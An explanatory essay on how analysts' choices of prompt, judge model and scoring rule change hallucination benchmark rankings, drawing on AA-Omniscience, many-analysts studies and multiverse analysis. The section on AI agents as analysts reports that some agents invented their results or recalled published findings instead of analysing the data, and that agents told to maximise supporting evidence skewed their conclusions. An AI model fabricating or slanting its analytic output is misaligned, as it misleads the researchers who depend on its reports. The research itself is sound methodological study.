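# How much hallucination benchmark results depend on the analyst's choices

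## What a hallucination benchmark measures and where choices enter

A hallucination benchmark measures how often a language model makes things up. Its operator asks several models a fixed set of questions, grades the answers and publishes a rate for each model. Companies and journalists then use these rates to claim that one model hallucinates less than another. The operator must decide how to word the prompt, how to get an answer from the model, who grades it and how to score it. Different decisions may change the rates, and sometimes which model ranks best.

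### The claim about Gemini 4 Carbon

In November 2026, two news reports ranked Google's new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, first on this measure. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) reported on 3 November that benchmarks showed it to be "the least likely to hallucinate". Ten days later, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that Carbon hallucinated on 4.2% of factual questions, the lowest rate of any model that got at least 45% of them right.

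Voss took the figure from AA-Omniscience v1.1, a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Martindale probably relied on the same company, since his headline also puts Carbon narrowly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as the company's overall index does. But the company's own figures match neither report. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives Carbon a hallucination rate of 11%, the second lowest after the 4% of Google's previous flagship, Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are both at 50%. On the day Carbon was announced, Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, had concluded the opposite from the test, that Carbon hallucinates more than its predecessor.

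The operator's benchmark page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Carbon got 58% of the questions right, and its 11% rate applies only to the other 42%. It answered about one in nine of those wrongly and mostly declined the rest or answered them in part, so its wrong answers come to between 4% and 5% of all questions. Voss's 4.2% may therefore be Argon's rate attached to the wrong model, or Carbon's wrong answers as a share of all questions. The claim is wrong on either reading, because Argon got 48% right, above the 45% threshold, and its figure is lower on both counts (4% of the questions it missed, about 2% of all questions).

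Carbon leads on the benchmark's net score, which credits correct answers and deducts wrong ones, with 54 points against 48 for Opus 5.5 and 46 for Argon. On accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads on the same page with 68%. The benchmark thus has three different leaders, depending on which measure is used. The leader also depends on which models are listed. On an earlier version of the page, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest hallucination rate for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, at 1%. A model can reach such a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question.

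The October figures support a narrower claim than the one in the headline. They show that Carbon had a lower hallucination rate than any listed model from another company on closed-book factual questions, under one operator's rules.

### Errors against the world and errors against a text

Broadly, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Each benchmark uses its own narrower definition. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, observe that the field has no agreed operational definition. They define a hallucination as a statement that is made without qualifying language and that a human expert judges to be incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. Few large benchmarks could apply this definition, because it requires an expert for every subject.

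The most useful way to divide hallucinations is by what the grader checks the statement against. A factual error conflicts with the world, such as the wrong year for a court ruling. An unfaithful statement conflicts with a text that the user supplied, or adds something the text does not contain, as when a summary of a contract includes a clause that is not in the contract. A statement can be one of these without being the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a model is asked where the games took place according to the document and answers "Paris", its answer is unfaithful to the text even though the games did take place in Paris.

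Bang and colleagues define hallucination as output that departs from the user's input (intrinsic hallucination) or from the model's training data (extrinsic hallucination), and they treat factual errors as a separate problem. If a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo 2021 as the latest Summer Olympics, the answer is out of date but consistent with its training data, so they would not call it a hallucination. A benchmark that checks answers against current facts would mark it wrong. The distinction makes sense for people who build models, because gaps in knowledge and a tendency to invent things need different fixes. It is hard for outsiders to apply because few developers publish their training data, so Bang and colleagues draw questions from Wikipedia and assume that most advanced models have trained on it.

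AA-Omniscience measures factual errors only. The models receive no documents or search tools, so Carbon's 11% doesn't show how faithfully it would summarise a report. Artificial Analysis tests for that in Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal work, by checking each piece of work against the source documents and giving no credit if it contains a material hallucination. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* describes a Google benchmark that tests answers about a supplied document separately from facts recalled from training.

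### One question through the pipeline

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, includes a sample question about coal coke, a fuel made by baking coal. The model has to state coke's higher heating value (the heat a given amount releases when burnt) in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The operator grades the response against a stored reference answer, 24.8.

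An automated agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote this question and the rest of the original 6,000 from published sources in 42 subject areas. It also rewrote or dropped ambiguous questions, and the team tested the set on models from many laboratories to keep it difficult. The choices at this step are the subjects, sources and difficulty, and they change over time. For v1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and revised faulty ones. Models then scored 2 points lower on average. The current set has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

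The question then goes into a prompt template, the fixed wording that surrounds every question. Jackson and colleagues name the topic, ask for the answer without explanation, and add that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly. That last instruction can directly affect the hallucination rate. An analyst who wanted to know how models behave with ordinary users, who seldom write such instructions, could reasonably leave it out.

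Next, the model answers the questions. A language model picks its words partly at random, so each answer is one of many possible samples. The operator decides how many samples to take (here one per question), whether the model may use tools (here not) and how much reasoning it may do first. Carbon ran at a setting called "high", and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ran at "max". For models with public weights, the operator also chooses a hosting company. In Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), which covers abilities other than factual recall, 24 of 103 hosted versions scored statistically significantly lower than the copy Artificial Analysis ran itself.

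A second model, the judge, compares the answer with 24.8 and returns one of four verdicts. The scoring rule then turns the verdicts into rates. Jackson and colleagues supply a sample answer for each verdict:

| Answer to the coke question | Judge's verdict | Effect on the hallucination rate | Effect on the net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8 | Correct | None: the rate leaves out correct answers | Raises it |
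| 25 | Partially correct | Lowers it | None |
| 28.0 | Incorrect | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Not certain without checking a source | Not attempted | Lowers it | None |

For the first version, Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge because it agreed with human graders more closely than the three other models they tried. The published rate is based on thousands of its verdicts. They also had to write the judge's instructions, which draw fine distinctions. When the reference answer is "100 million", the judge should accept 100.2 million as correct. When it is 28 (in millions), the judge should mark 28.1 million only partially correct, because it gives more detail than the question required. The verdict on "25" is just as open to dispute. A strict grader could call it wrong because the question required a decimal place, while a lenient one could call it right because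 24.8 rounds to 25.

Finally, the analyst chooses which models to compare, at which settings, and on which metric. The result can go out of date quickly. On 27 October Opus 5.5 led on net score, and a day later Carbon did. By 17 November two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were first and second on accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

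A specification is one complete set of choices, from the questions to the scoring rule. A published hallucination rate comes from one specification.

### Chance, repeated runs and choices

Carbon's 11% and Argon's 4% could have come out differently for three reasons: the questions that happened to be in the set, the randomness in the models' answers, and the operator's choices.

The 3,000 questions stand in for a much larger stock of questions that the operator might have asked. Another 3,000 from the same stock would give a slightly different rate. A confidence interval expresses how different. For a rate p measured on n responses, the usual 95% interval is approximately

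p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If an operator drew fresh sets of questions again and again and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the rate that the model would show on the whole stock. Carbon missed 42% of 3,000 questions, which makes n about 1,260, and with p = 0.11 the interval is 11% ± 1.7 points. For Argon, with about 1,560 missed questions, it is 4% ± 1.0. The interval for the difference between them runs from about 5 to 9 points. It excludes zero, so the luck of the questions is a poor explanation for Argon's lead. The 39 points between Carbon and Opus 5.5 are safer still. Carbon's lead over the next model on the list, Command A+ at 14%, is a closer call: the gap is 3 points and the margin on it is somewhere between 2 and 2.5. (The formula treats the questions as independent of one another. Questions on the same narrow topic are not quite that, so the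 true intervals are probably a little wider.)

Results also vary between identical runs. A model given the coke question twice under the same settings may answer 24.8 once and 28.0 the next time. Jackson and colleagues justify their single run by ten repetitions on a sample of models, in which the net score had a standard deviation below 0.005. This figure is presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, because on the published scale of −100 to 100 a single answer changing from a refusal to an error moves the score by 0.017. It would then equal half a point on the published scale, which is small beside the 6 points between Carbon and Opus 5.5. However, it applies only to the net score, and the hallucination rate is calculated from fewer responses and may vary more. Bang and colleagues hold that in any benchmark, differences between models should exceed differences between runs of one model.

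The usual interval accounts for the first of these problems, the finite set of questions. When each question is run only once, the interval also includes some of the randomness in individual answers, but it doesn't show how much. It leaves out anything that shifts a whole run at once, such as a fault at the hosting company. It also leaves out the effect of the operator's choices, because the formula treats the prompt, the judge and the scoring rule as fixed, and more data will not change that. When Artificial Analysis updated its Endpoint Accuracy Index, it raised the number of repeats on a long-document test from 10 to 25, and the average interval shrank from ±4.7 to ±2.6 points. The same update introduced a new judge and corrected two reference answers, and the company warned that raw scores were no longer comparable with the old ones. Neither the old intervals nor the new ones show how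 much these changes shifted the scores.

This suggests a stricter test for comparative claims than a single interval. A claim holds under a specification if the difference between the models keeps its direction and the interval for that difference excludes zero. A claim that holds under many reasonable specifications deserves more trust than one tested only under the specification its author chose.

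Critics often call such choices "arbitrary", which here means that another competent analyst could have made them differently and defended the decision, not that they were careless or random. Many-analysts studies in other sciences have found that competent analysts often do choose differently. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge several such choices of their own. They deduct a full point for a wrong answer and mention half a point as an alternative. With the half-point deduction, a model that answers everything and is right half the time would score 25 instead of 0. They also had GPT-5 write all the questions, and concede that the wording may suit models of the same family and that using several authoring models would be better.

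Plain mistakes differ from choices that analysts can defend either way. Bang and colleagues found incorrect reference answers in TruthfulQA, an older and widely used benchmark, and no competent analyst would defend keeping them. But an analyst can defend keeping the instruction that it is better to admit ignorance than to be wrong, because a well-designed product would include it, or dropping it, because most users never write it. Two analysts who choose differently may well publish different hallucination rates for the same model.

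## What happens when many teams analyse the same data

Researchers in several sciences have measured how much results vary when competent analysts work independently. In a many-analysts study, the organisers give several teams the same question and dataset. Each team chooses the analysis it thinks best and reports an estimate and a conclusion. The organisers then convert the estimates to a common scale and examine their spread. Because every team has the same data, the differences come from the analysts' choices or mistakes, not from chance in who answered a survey.

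Even in a simple analysis, the analyst has to decide which cases to exclude, how to turn answers into a variable, what else to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. Ten decisions with two options each give 1,024 possible analyses, and a published paper usually reports one of them, perhaps with a few checks. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths. They argued that it causes trouble even for an honest analyst who settles on a hypothesis in advance and doesn't try different analyses in search of a result, because she could have made any of these choices differently and defended it equally well.

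### Football, brain scans and immigration

In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Each team reported an odds ratio, the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players divided by the odds for the lightest-skinned, so 1 means no difference. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players and nine did not. Most teams disagreed less than the range suggests, since two outliers account for the top of it and most estimates were fairly close to the median.

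Brain imaging gives analysts even more choices, because raw scans need many processing steps. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the scans of 108 people who had made risky decisions, and asked them to test nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. No two teams used the same workflow, and their verdicts on the hypotheses varied considerably, even among teams whose brain maps had been very similar at an intermediate stage. When the organisers pooled the teams' results statistically, they found substantial agreement about which regions were active. Part of the disagreement therefore arose when teams turned similar maps into yes-or-no answers.

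Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) made the most detailed attempt to trace disagreement to its causes in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*. They recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care, using survey data from 31 countries. Every researcher who finished became a co-author whatever the result, so nobody needed a striking finding to publish. The teams also submitted their analysis plans before running the analyses.

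The 71 teams with numerical results produced 1,253 estimates. A quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, while 17% were significantly positive and the rest were not distinguishable from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and said in the other 12 that it could not be tested with the data.

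Breznau and colleagues then recorded the decisions behind every model and tested whether 107 of those decisions, together with the researchers' expertise and beliefs, could explain the spread in results. These factors left 95.2% of the variance unexplained, and neither skill nor prior attitudes to immigration had a significant association with the results. The 95.2% is less dramatic than it sounds because, as Engzell (2023) pointed out in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, it mixes differences between teams with differences among the many models that a single team ran. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) reported that 11.2% of the total variance was between teams, which they said was still enough to produce the broad disagreement in conclusions. Of that between-team variance, 82.4% remained unexplained.

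### One hundred published claims

The organisers of these studies chose their own questions, and may have chosen ones on which analysts were especially likely to disagree. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, avoided this by drawing on a stratified random sample of papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, covering fields from criminology to marketing. They selected 100 with usable data, took one claim about the direction of an effect from each, and gave it, with the data and the original article, to at least five analysts who worked alone. In all, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

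Each analyst had two tasks. In the first, they could run any number of analyses but had to reach one conclusion about whether the data supported the claim. In the second, they produced a single statistic that the organisers could compare with a single result in the paper. The organisers sometimes specified which cases or measures to use in the second task but left the statistical method open.

To compare results from different methods, Aczel and colleagues converted them where possible to Cohen's d, a standard unit for the size of an effect. In its simplest form it is

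d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation

Suppose pupils' test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a new teaching method raises the average by 5. Then d is 0.5. Aczel and colleagues counted a reanalysis as matching the original if it came within 0.05 of it, which in this example is half a point on the test. That is a strict standard, and they also reported looser ones:

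| What has to agree | How closely | Share that agrees |
|---|---|---|
| One reanalysis with the original effect size | Within 0.05 | 34% of reanalyses |
| One reanalysis with the original effect size | Within 0.20 | 57% of reanalyses |
| All of a study's reanalyses with its original effect size | Within 0.05 | 5% of studies |
| All of a study's reanalyses with its original effect size | Within 0.20 | 23% of studies |
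| Analysts' conclusions with the original claim | All analysts | 34% of claims |
| Analysts' conclusions with the original claim | More than half | 80% of claims |

Of the individual reanalyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original paper, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Analysts who disagreed with a paper nearly always found too little evidence for its claim rather than evidence against it.

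The share of claims with unanimous support depends on how many analysts look at each one. If every reanalysis had the same independent 74% chance of agreeing with the paper, five analysts would all agree for about 22% of claims. The actual share is 34%, so the disagreement must be concentrated in some claims, while others are fairly secure. With fifty analysts per claim, unanimity would probably be rarer, so the 34% doesn't measure the proportion of social science that is sound.

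Effects also tended to be smaller in the reanalyses. The average effect was 0.73 in the original papers and 0.49 in the reanalyses, and the median fell from 0.43 to 0.35. Aczel and colleagues suggest that the original authors leaned towards large effects, the reanalysts towards small ones, or both. The selection of claims may also have contributed, because each came from a statistically significant result. Results selected partly because they were large will tend to be smaller when calculated in other ways.

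Claims from experiments held up better than claims from observational data, where researchers record what happens without intervening. Nearly half of the experimental claims were supported by every reanalyst, compared with less than a third of the observational ones. Aczel and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because experimenters control how their data are produced and deal with fewer variables, which leaves fewer choices in the analysis. Reanalyses of experiments still varied substantially.

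Expertise did not seem to matter. Analysts who rated their own statistical skills higher were no more likely to match the original result, but most rated themselves highly, so there were few beginners to compare them with. Analyses that peer evaluators rated best agreed with the papers no more often than those they rated medium. Sample size made no visible difference either, and sample sizes were distributed almost identically for matching and non-matching results. A bigger sample does not change an analyst's decision to leave out a group of cases.

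These comparisons are descriptive, because Aczel and colleagues ran no significance tests. They had to leave out papers whose data they could not get or whose result did not reproduce with the original method, so the sample is probably sounder than the literature as a whole. Five analysts cannot cover the full range of defensible analyses. All five had seen the original paper, which may have led them to choose similar methods, though some may have wanted to find something new. Some of the differences may come from weak analysis by the reanalysts or the original authors.

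### Objections to the evidence

The most damaging criticism of the football study is that its teams did not all answer the same question. "Are dark-skinned players more likely to receive red cards?" can mean a plain comparison of two rates, in which case an analyst should adjust for nothing. It can also mean "do referees discriminate?", in which case she should adjust for factors such as a player's position, since defenders receive more red cards. Some teams addressed neither question and looked for whatever best predicted red cards, and a few tried unorthodox methods to add variety. When the question is fixed as one about discrimination, 486 defensible models of the same data give odds ratios with nearly the same median as the original teams' results, but a standard deviation of 0.06 instead of 0.45.

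Engzell similarly objected that the immigration study's two measures of immigration and six of policy support amount to several hypotheses. Breznau and Rinke replied that they had set up a situation social scientists commonly face, with a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. They accepted that a sharper question might reduce the spread of results but thought the evidence on this was missing.

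In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025) had 146 teams estimate how far a US immigration policy, Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, changed the chance that eligible people worked full-time. Each team did the task three times. In the first round, the teams made most of the choices themselves. In the second, the organisers told them exactly which groups to compare, and in the third they also gave them cleaned data. The middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points in the first round, 4.0 in the second and 2.4 in the third. Huntington-Klein and Portner attribute most of the surprising increase in the second round to teams that did not fully follow the instructions. The later fall in variance was not statistically significant. Still, the teams' sample sizes, which had differed by hundreds of thousands of people, became practically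 identical once everyone had the cleaned data.

A clear question therefore helps, but probably less than the football example suggests, and only if analysts translate it into an analysis in the same way. Even when the teams had the same question, comparison groups and cleaned data, they did not all get the same number.

Another objection is that some of the analyses are worse than others, and that the better ones would agree. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, attribute some of the variability in such studies to three pitfalls that analysts could avoid. The usual reply is that measures of quality do not predict the results. In the football study, peer ratings of the analyses did not account for the variability, according to the abstract reprinted in RealKM's *2018's top 100 journal articles* (2019). Huntington-Klein and Portner found no effect of either the researchers'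 experience or peer review.

This reply is only partly convincing. The peer evaluators recruited by Aczel and colleagues read descriptions of the analyses but did not check the code, so a sensible plan with a programming mistake could pass. Breznau and colleagues did check their teams' code, and some results changed after they reported mistakes. Some of the spread in these studies is surely error, but the evidence shows that choosing a well-qualified analyst would not be enough to remove the spread.

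Counting significant results can also exaggerate disagreement. Suppose one team estimates an odds ratio of 1.30 with an interval from 1.05 to 1.61, and another estimates 1.28 with an interval from 0.97 to 1.69. Their estimates are almost the same, but only the first interval excludes 1, so a tally counts the first result as significant and the second as not. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, made this criticism of the immigration study. Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023), in *Reply to Mathur et al.*, largely conceded the point and wrote that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes. They noted, though, that the teams in their study had relied on significance too, because the share of a team's results that were significant was by far the best predictor of its conclusion.

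The objection has less force against Aczel and colleagues, who compared effect sizes directly and still found 43% of them more than 0.20 away from the original. But it helps explain why so many of their analysts called a result inconclusive and so few reversed it. A model comparison can also become inconclusive or reverse. If Carbon's lead over another model shrinks until the interval includes zero, the claim that Carbon is ahead fails under that specification, but this is much weaker evidence against the claim than a result in which the other model leads.

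### AI agents as the analysts

Recruiting hundreds of researchers takes months or years. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) instead used AI agents, which are language models that write and run their own code. The agents tested three hypotheses: the one from the football study, one about whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and one about whether people who watch more television news hold political views that fit their ideology more closely. To prevent the ambiguity in the football study, they specified the exact quantity to estimate. They used four models from Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family, for a total of 4,946 runs. Another AI agent then audited each run, and 3,303 passed.

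The runs that passed still gave different results. On the television question, the estimates ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as how many variables the agent adjusted for and how it combined different election years.

Bertran and colleagues also assigned the analysts their attitudes, which is hard to do with people. They gave each agent instructions for one of five personas. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as probably true. A fourth told the agent to search for the strongest defensible evidence in favour, and the fifth told it to maximise that evidence by whatever means. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the fifth persona than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the television data and 66 on the programming data. Telling agents to search for supporting evidence changed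 their conclusions much more than describing the hypothesis as likely or unlikely, which made only a modest difference.

Even under the same persona, different models reached quite different support rates on the football and programming data, though their rates were closer on the television data. The audit removed more than half of the runs under the two evidence-seeking personas, compared with just over a fifth under the others. This narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it.

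These agents are imperfect substitutes for human analysts. In pilot runs, some invented their results, and others recalled the published football findings from training instead of analysing the data. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four models under test, and Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to evaluate such auditors. However, another test supports the case for precise questions. When Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the written method of one human team that had analysed the football data, and let them fill in the gaps, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's own.

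Other data have proved much less sensitive. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, had AI agents reproduce and then stress-test findings from 20 papers based on a US cancer registry. The agents fully reproduced 579 findings and flagged 55 of them (9.5%) as ones that a defensible alternative choice might seriously change. Experts reviewed ten of the flags and rejected nine, leaving one for further review. Liu and colleagues conclude that these medical findings are highly robust to the alternatives they tested. Part of the contrast is probably because many of the registry findings are descriptive, such as the average age at diagnosis of a rare breast cancer, and leave an analyst few decisions. The main test also changed one choice at a time, so it could miss cases in which several small changes add up.

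### From survey data to benchmarks

A benchmark comparison is more like an experiment than like the immigration study. The operator puts the same questions to every model and does not need to adjust for differences in who answered, so there is some reason to expect fewer disputes about statistical modelling. But percentages such as the 74% of reanalyses that agreed with published social science are almost no guide to how many claims about hallucination would hold up. Only tests on the models themselves can settle that.

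The problem of the ambiguous question does carry over, because the claim that Carbon is the least likely to hallucinate is just as open to interpretation. Two evaluators who read it differently will disagree for the same reason the football teams did. The results on expertise suggest that a well-qualified evaluator, like a larger set of questions, does not make up for testing only one specification.

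The largest difference is in where the data come from. The immigration teams worked with surveys carried out between 1985 and 2016 and could not ask the respondents again in different words. An evaluator can put the coal-coke question to a model again with a new prompt, as often as the budget allows. The evaluator also makes many choices before there are any data. The prompt and the sampling settings affect the answers themselves, whereas the judge and the scoring rule apply to answers that already exist. Many-analysts studies are a close parallel only for grading and scoring, since their teams never varied how interviewers asked the questions.

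Cheap data also make it easier to find which choice causes a difference. Breznau and colleagues could only compare teams that differed in many ways at once, which is one reason so much of the spread remained unexplained. A benchmark evaluator can change only the judge and compare the results. Aczel and colleagues propose combining reanalysis with replication on new data. When a claim holds under one method and fails under another, the method is responsible if the same pattern returns in study after study, but not if it changes at random. In survey research, each of those studies needs new respondents, whereas a hallucination benchmark needs another batch of questions, two judges and some computing time. Writing good questions and checking the answers by hand can still be expensive. Outsiders cannot run this test on the current AA-Omniscience questions, which are private.

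## How a multiverse analysis tests a comparison

In a multiverse analysis, a single analyst, rather than many teams, lists the reasonable ways to carry out a study, runs all of them or a large sample, and reports the whole spread of results. Sara Steegen, Andrew Gelman and two colleagues introduced the method under this name in 2016. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman later described its original purpose as mainly critical, to show what researchers could have reported had they processed the same data differently. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson contributed a standard way to plot the results and a statistical test that covers all of them together in *Specification Curve*, a 2015 working paper whose final version appeared in 2020.

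### Listing the specifications

The analyst first lists the choices, from the question set to the scoring rule, and the options she could defend for each. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the method, suggests testing an option by asking whether the analysis would get through peer review if it were the only one in the paper. She can collect options from published work, from a panel of experts, or from independent analysts who each propose one.

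Each combination of options is a possible specification. Some options are defensible separately but not together, so the analyst removes those combinations. For example, a prompt might forbid the model to decline, while a scoring rule divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. With that prompt, nearly all of those questions have wrong answers, so every model scores close to 100%. Simonsohn and colleagues also remove near-duplicates, such as adding 1 or 1.1 to a variable before taking its logarithm. If too many specifications remain, the analyst can run a random sample of them. Short and colleagues advise registering the list of specifications and the reasons for each exclusion in advance, which makes it harder to drop a specification because its result is unwelcome.

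### An invented comparison

Take the claim that model A hallucinates less than model B. Let H_A(s) and H_B(s) be their hallucination rates under specification s. The difference is

D(s) = H_B(s) − H_A(s)

A positive D(s) supports the claim. Over N specifications,

survival share = (number with D(s) > 0 and an interval that excludes zero) / N

reversal share = (number with D(s) < 0) / N

The remaining specifications are inconclusive. A reversal whose interval includes zero is only weak evidence for the opposite claim, so these reversals are worth counting separately.

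The numbers in the following example are invented. An evaluator puts 1,000 questions to both models with two prompts: a plain one, and a cautious one which adds that admitting ignorance is better than guessing. Two judges grade the answers. The lenient judge accepts rounded figures and the strict judge does not. There are three scoring rules:

- **Errors per question** divides wrong answers by all 1,000 questions.
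- **Errors and partials per question** also counts partially correct answers as errors.
- **Errors per missed question** divides wrong answers by the questions the model did not answer correctly, as Artificial Analysis does.

With the plain prompt and the lenient judge, A gives 210 wrong answers and B gives 270. Their errors per question are 21% and 27%, so D is 6.0 points. The margin on that difference is

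1.96 × √(0.21 × 0.79/1000 + 0.27 × 0.73/1000) = 3.7 points

The interval runs from 2.3 to 9.7, which excludes zero, so the claim still holds. The formula treats the two models' answers as independent, but both models answer the same questions, so a paired calculation would usually give a somewhat narrower interval. Each model missed 440 questions, so the errors per missed question are 47.7% and 61.4%. That difference is larger, at 13.6 points, but its margin of error is also larger because the rates come from fewer responses.

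| Prompt and judge | Errors per question | Errors and partials per question | Errors per missed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, lenient | 6.0 ± 3.7, survives | 6.0 ± 3.9, survives | 13.6 ± 6.5, survives |
| Plain, strict | 1.0 ± 3.9, inconclusive | 0.0 ± 4.1, inconclusive | 9.4 ± 6.3, survives |
| Cautious, lenient | 5.0 ± 3.0, survives | 3.0 ± 3.3, inconclusive | 11.9 ± 5.8, survives |
| Cautious, strict | 1.0 ± 3.2, inconclusive | −4.0 ± 3.6, reverses | 7.5 ± 5.7, survives |

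The claim survives in 7 of the 12 specifications (58%) and reverses in 1 (8%). The other 4 are inconclusive.

### Finding the choice that matters

To draw a specification curve, the analyst sorts the differences from lowest to highest and plots each as a dot, usually with its interval. A grid underneath shows which options produced each dot. If one option's marks cluster at one end, that option is probably raising or lowering the differences.

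In the invented example, the four lowest dots all come from the strict judge. The claim fails in 4 of the 6 specifications with that judge and in 1 of the 6 with the lenient one. The five failures divide almost evenly between the two prompts. The analyst can also compare specifications that differ in only one choice. Replacing the lenient judge with the strict one lowers D by 5.1 points on average, and replacing the plain prompt with the cautious one lowers it by 1.9.

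She should then read the answers on which the judges disagree. She might find that model A often rounds its figures and that the strict judge marks the rounded answers wrong. In that case, the judges disagree about whether rounding counts as hallucination, which is much more useful to know than the figure of 58%.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) is a real example of this design, though it tests the overall quality of answers rather than hallucination. A judge, GPT-4.1, compared stored answers by GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 coding and mathematics prompts. Yorke varied three things in the judge's instructions: the criteria, whether the judge reasoned before its verdict, and whether it received a description of the task. A score above 50 favours GPT-4.1 mini. The four setups with reasoning scored between 52.96 and 53.87, and the four without it scored between 49.36 and 49.92. Omitting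 the reasoning lowered the score by 3.7 points on average, while each of the other two changes moved it by less than 0.4.

Whether GPT-4.1 mini had a lead therefore depended on one choice. The lower scores look more like a tie than a reversal, since they are close to 50 and the judge called many more ties when it gave only a verdict. Yorke also cautions that, under the original criteria, the verdict-only option removed other instructions, including one to check for errors. The missing reasoning may therefore not be the only cause of the shift.

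Sometimes no single choice determines the direction of a result. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) plotted 4,392 specifications that AI agents had run on immigration and support for welfare. No one choice fully separated the positive results from the negative ones, because the direction depended on combinations of choices. Similarly, the reversal in the invented table appears only when the cautious prompt, the strict judge and the penalty for partial answers are used together.

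### Rankings of more than two models

A leaderboard makes many comparative claims at once. Kendall's tau (τ) measures how well two rankings of the same models agree. Take every possible pair of models and check whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. Then

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

For m models there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Identical rankings give a τ of 1, and reversed rankings give −1. Without ties, the share of inverted pairs is (1 − τ)/2.

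*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ranked 15 models under three versions of its prompts. The average τ between versions was 0.683 for the overall score, so about 17 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. The top and bottom groups stayed apart, and most of the changes were in the middle of the table, where a change of 0.01 or 0.02 in score could move a model several places.

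Tau counts a swap between two nearly equal models as heavily as a swap between two very different ones. It can also stay high when the top model changes. If only the top two of 15 models trade places, τ is still 0.98. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026), which ranked prompts rather than models, found that the best prompt could change between runs even when the rankings looked consistent overall. An analyst testing the claim that a model is the least likely to hallucinate should therefore also report how often that model ranks first.

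### Measuring differently and measuring something else

The main objection to multiverse analysis is that some specifications are worse than others, and some answer a different question. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn that a few poorly justified options can swamp the good ones. Five choices with two options each produce 32 specifications. If one option in each pair is clearly better, a careful researcher would run only one of the 32, or about 3%.

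They demonstrated this with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation directly increased depression by 0.20 on a standardised scale. They first combined every measure of inflammation, every set of control variables and every rule for outliers, which gave 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, only 27% of the estimates were statistically significant, and some of those had the wrong sign. Then they kept only the options they could justify on principle. Six specifications remained, all significant, with estimates from 0.14 to 0.16. (These fall short of 0.20 because the measures of inflammation are imperfect.)

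The result is less reassuring because choosing the right six required knowing fatigue's causal role. Del Giudice and Gangestad also built a second set of six on the plausible but wrong assumption that inflammation causes depression partly through fatigue. None of those six found a significant effect, and the data could not show which assumption was correct. In such cases, they advise keeping the two sets apart and reporting both. They would combine options in one multiverse only when there is good reason to expect them to be practically equivalent, and would drop any option known to be worse.

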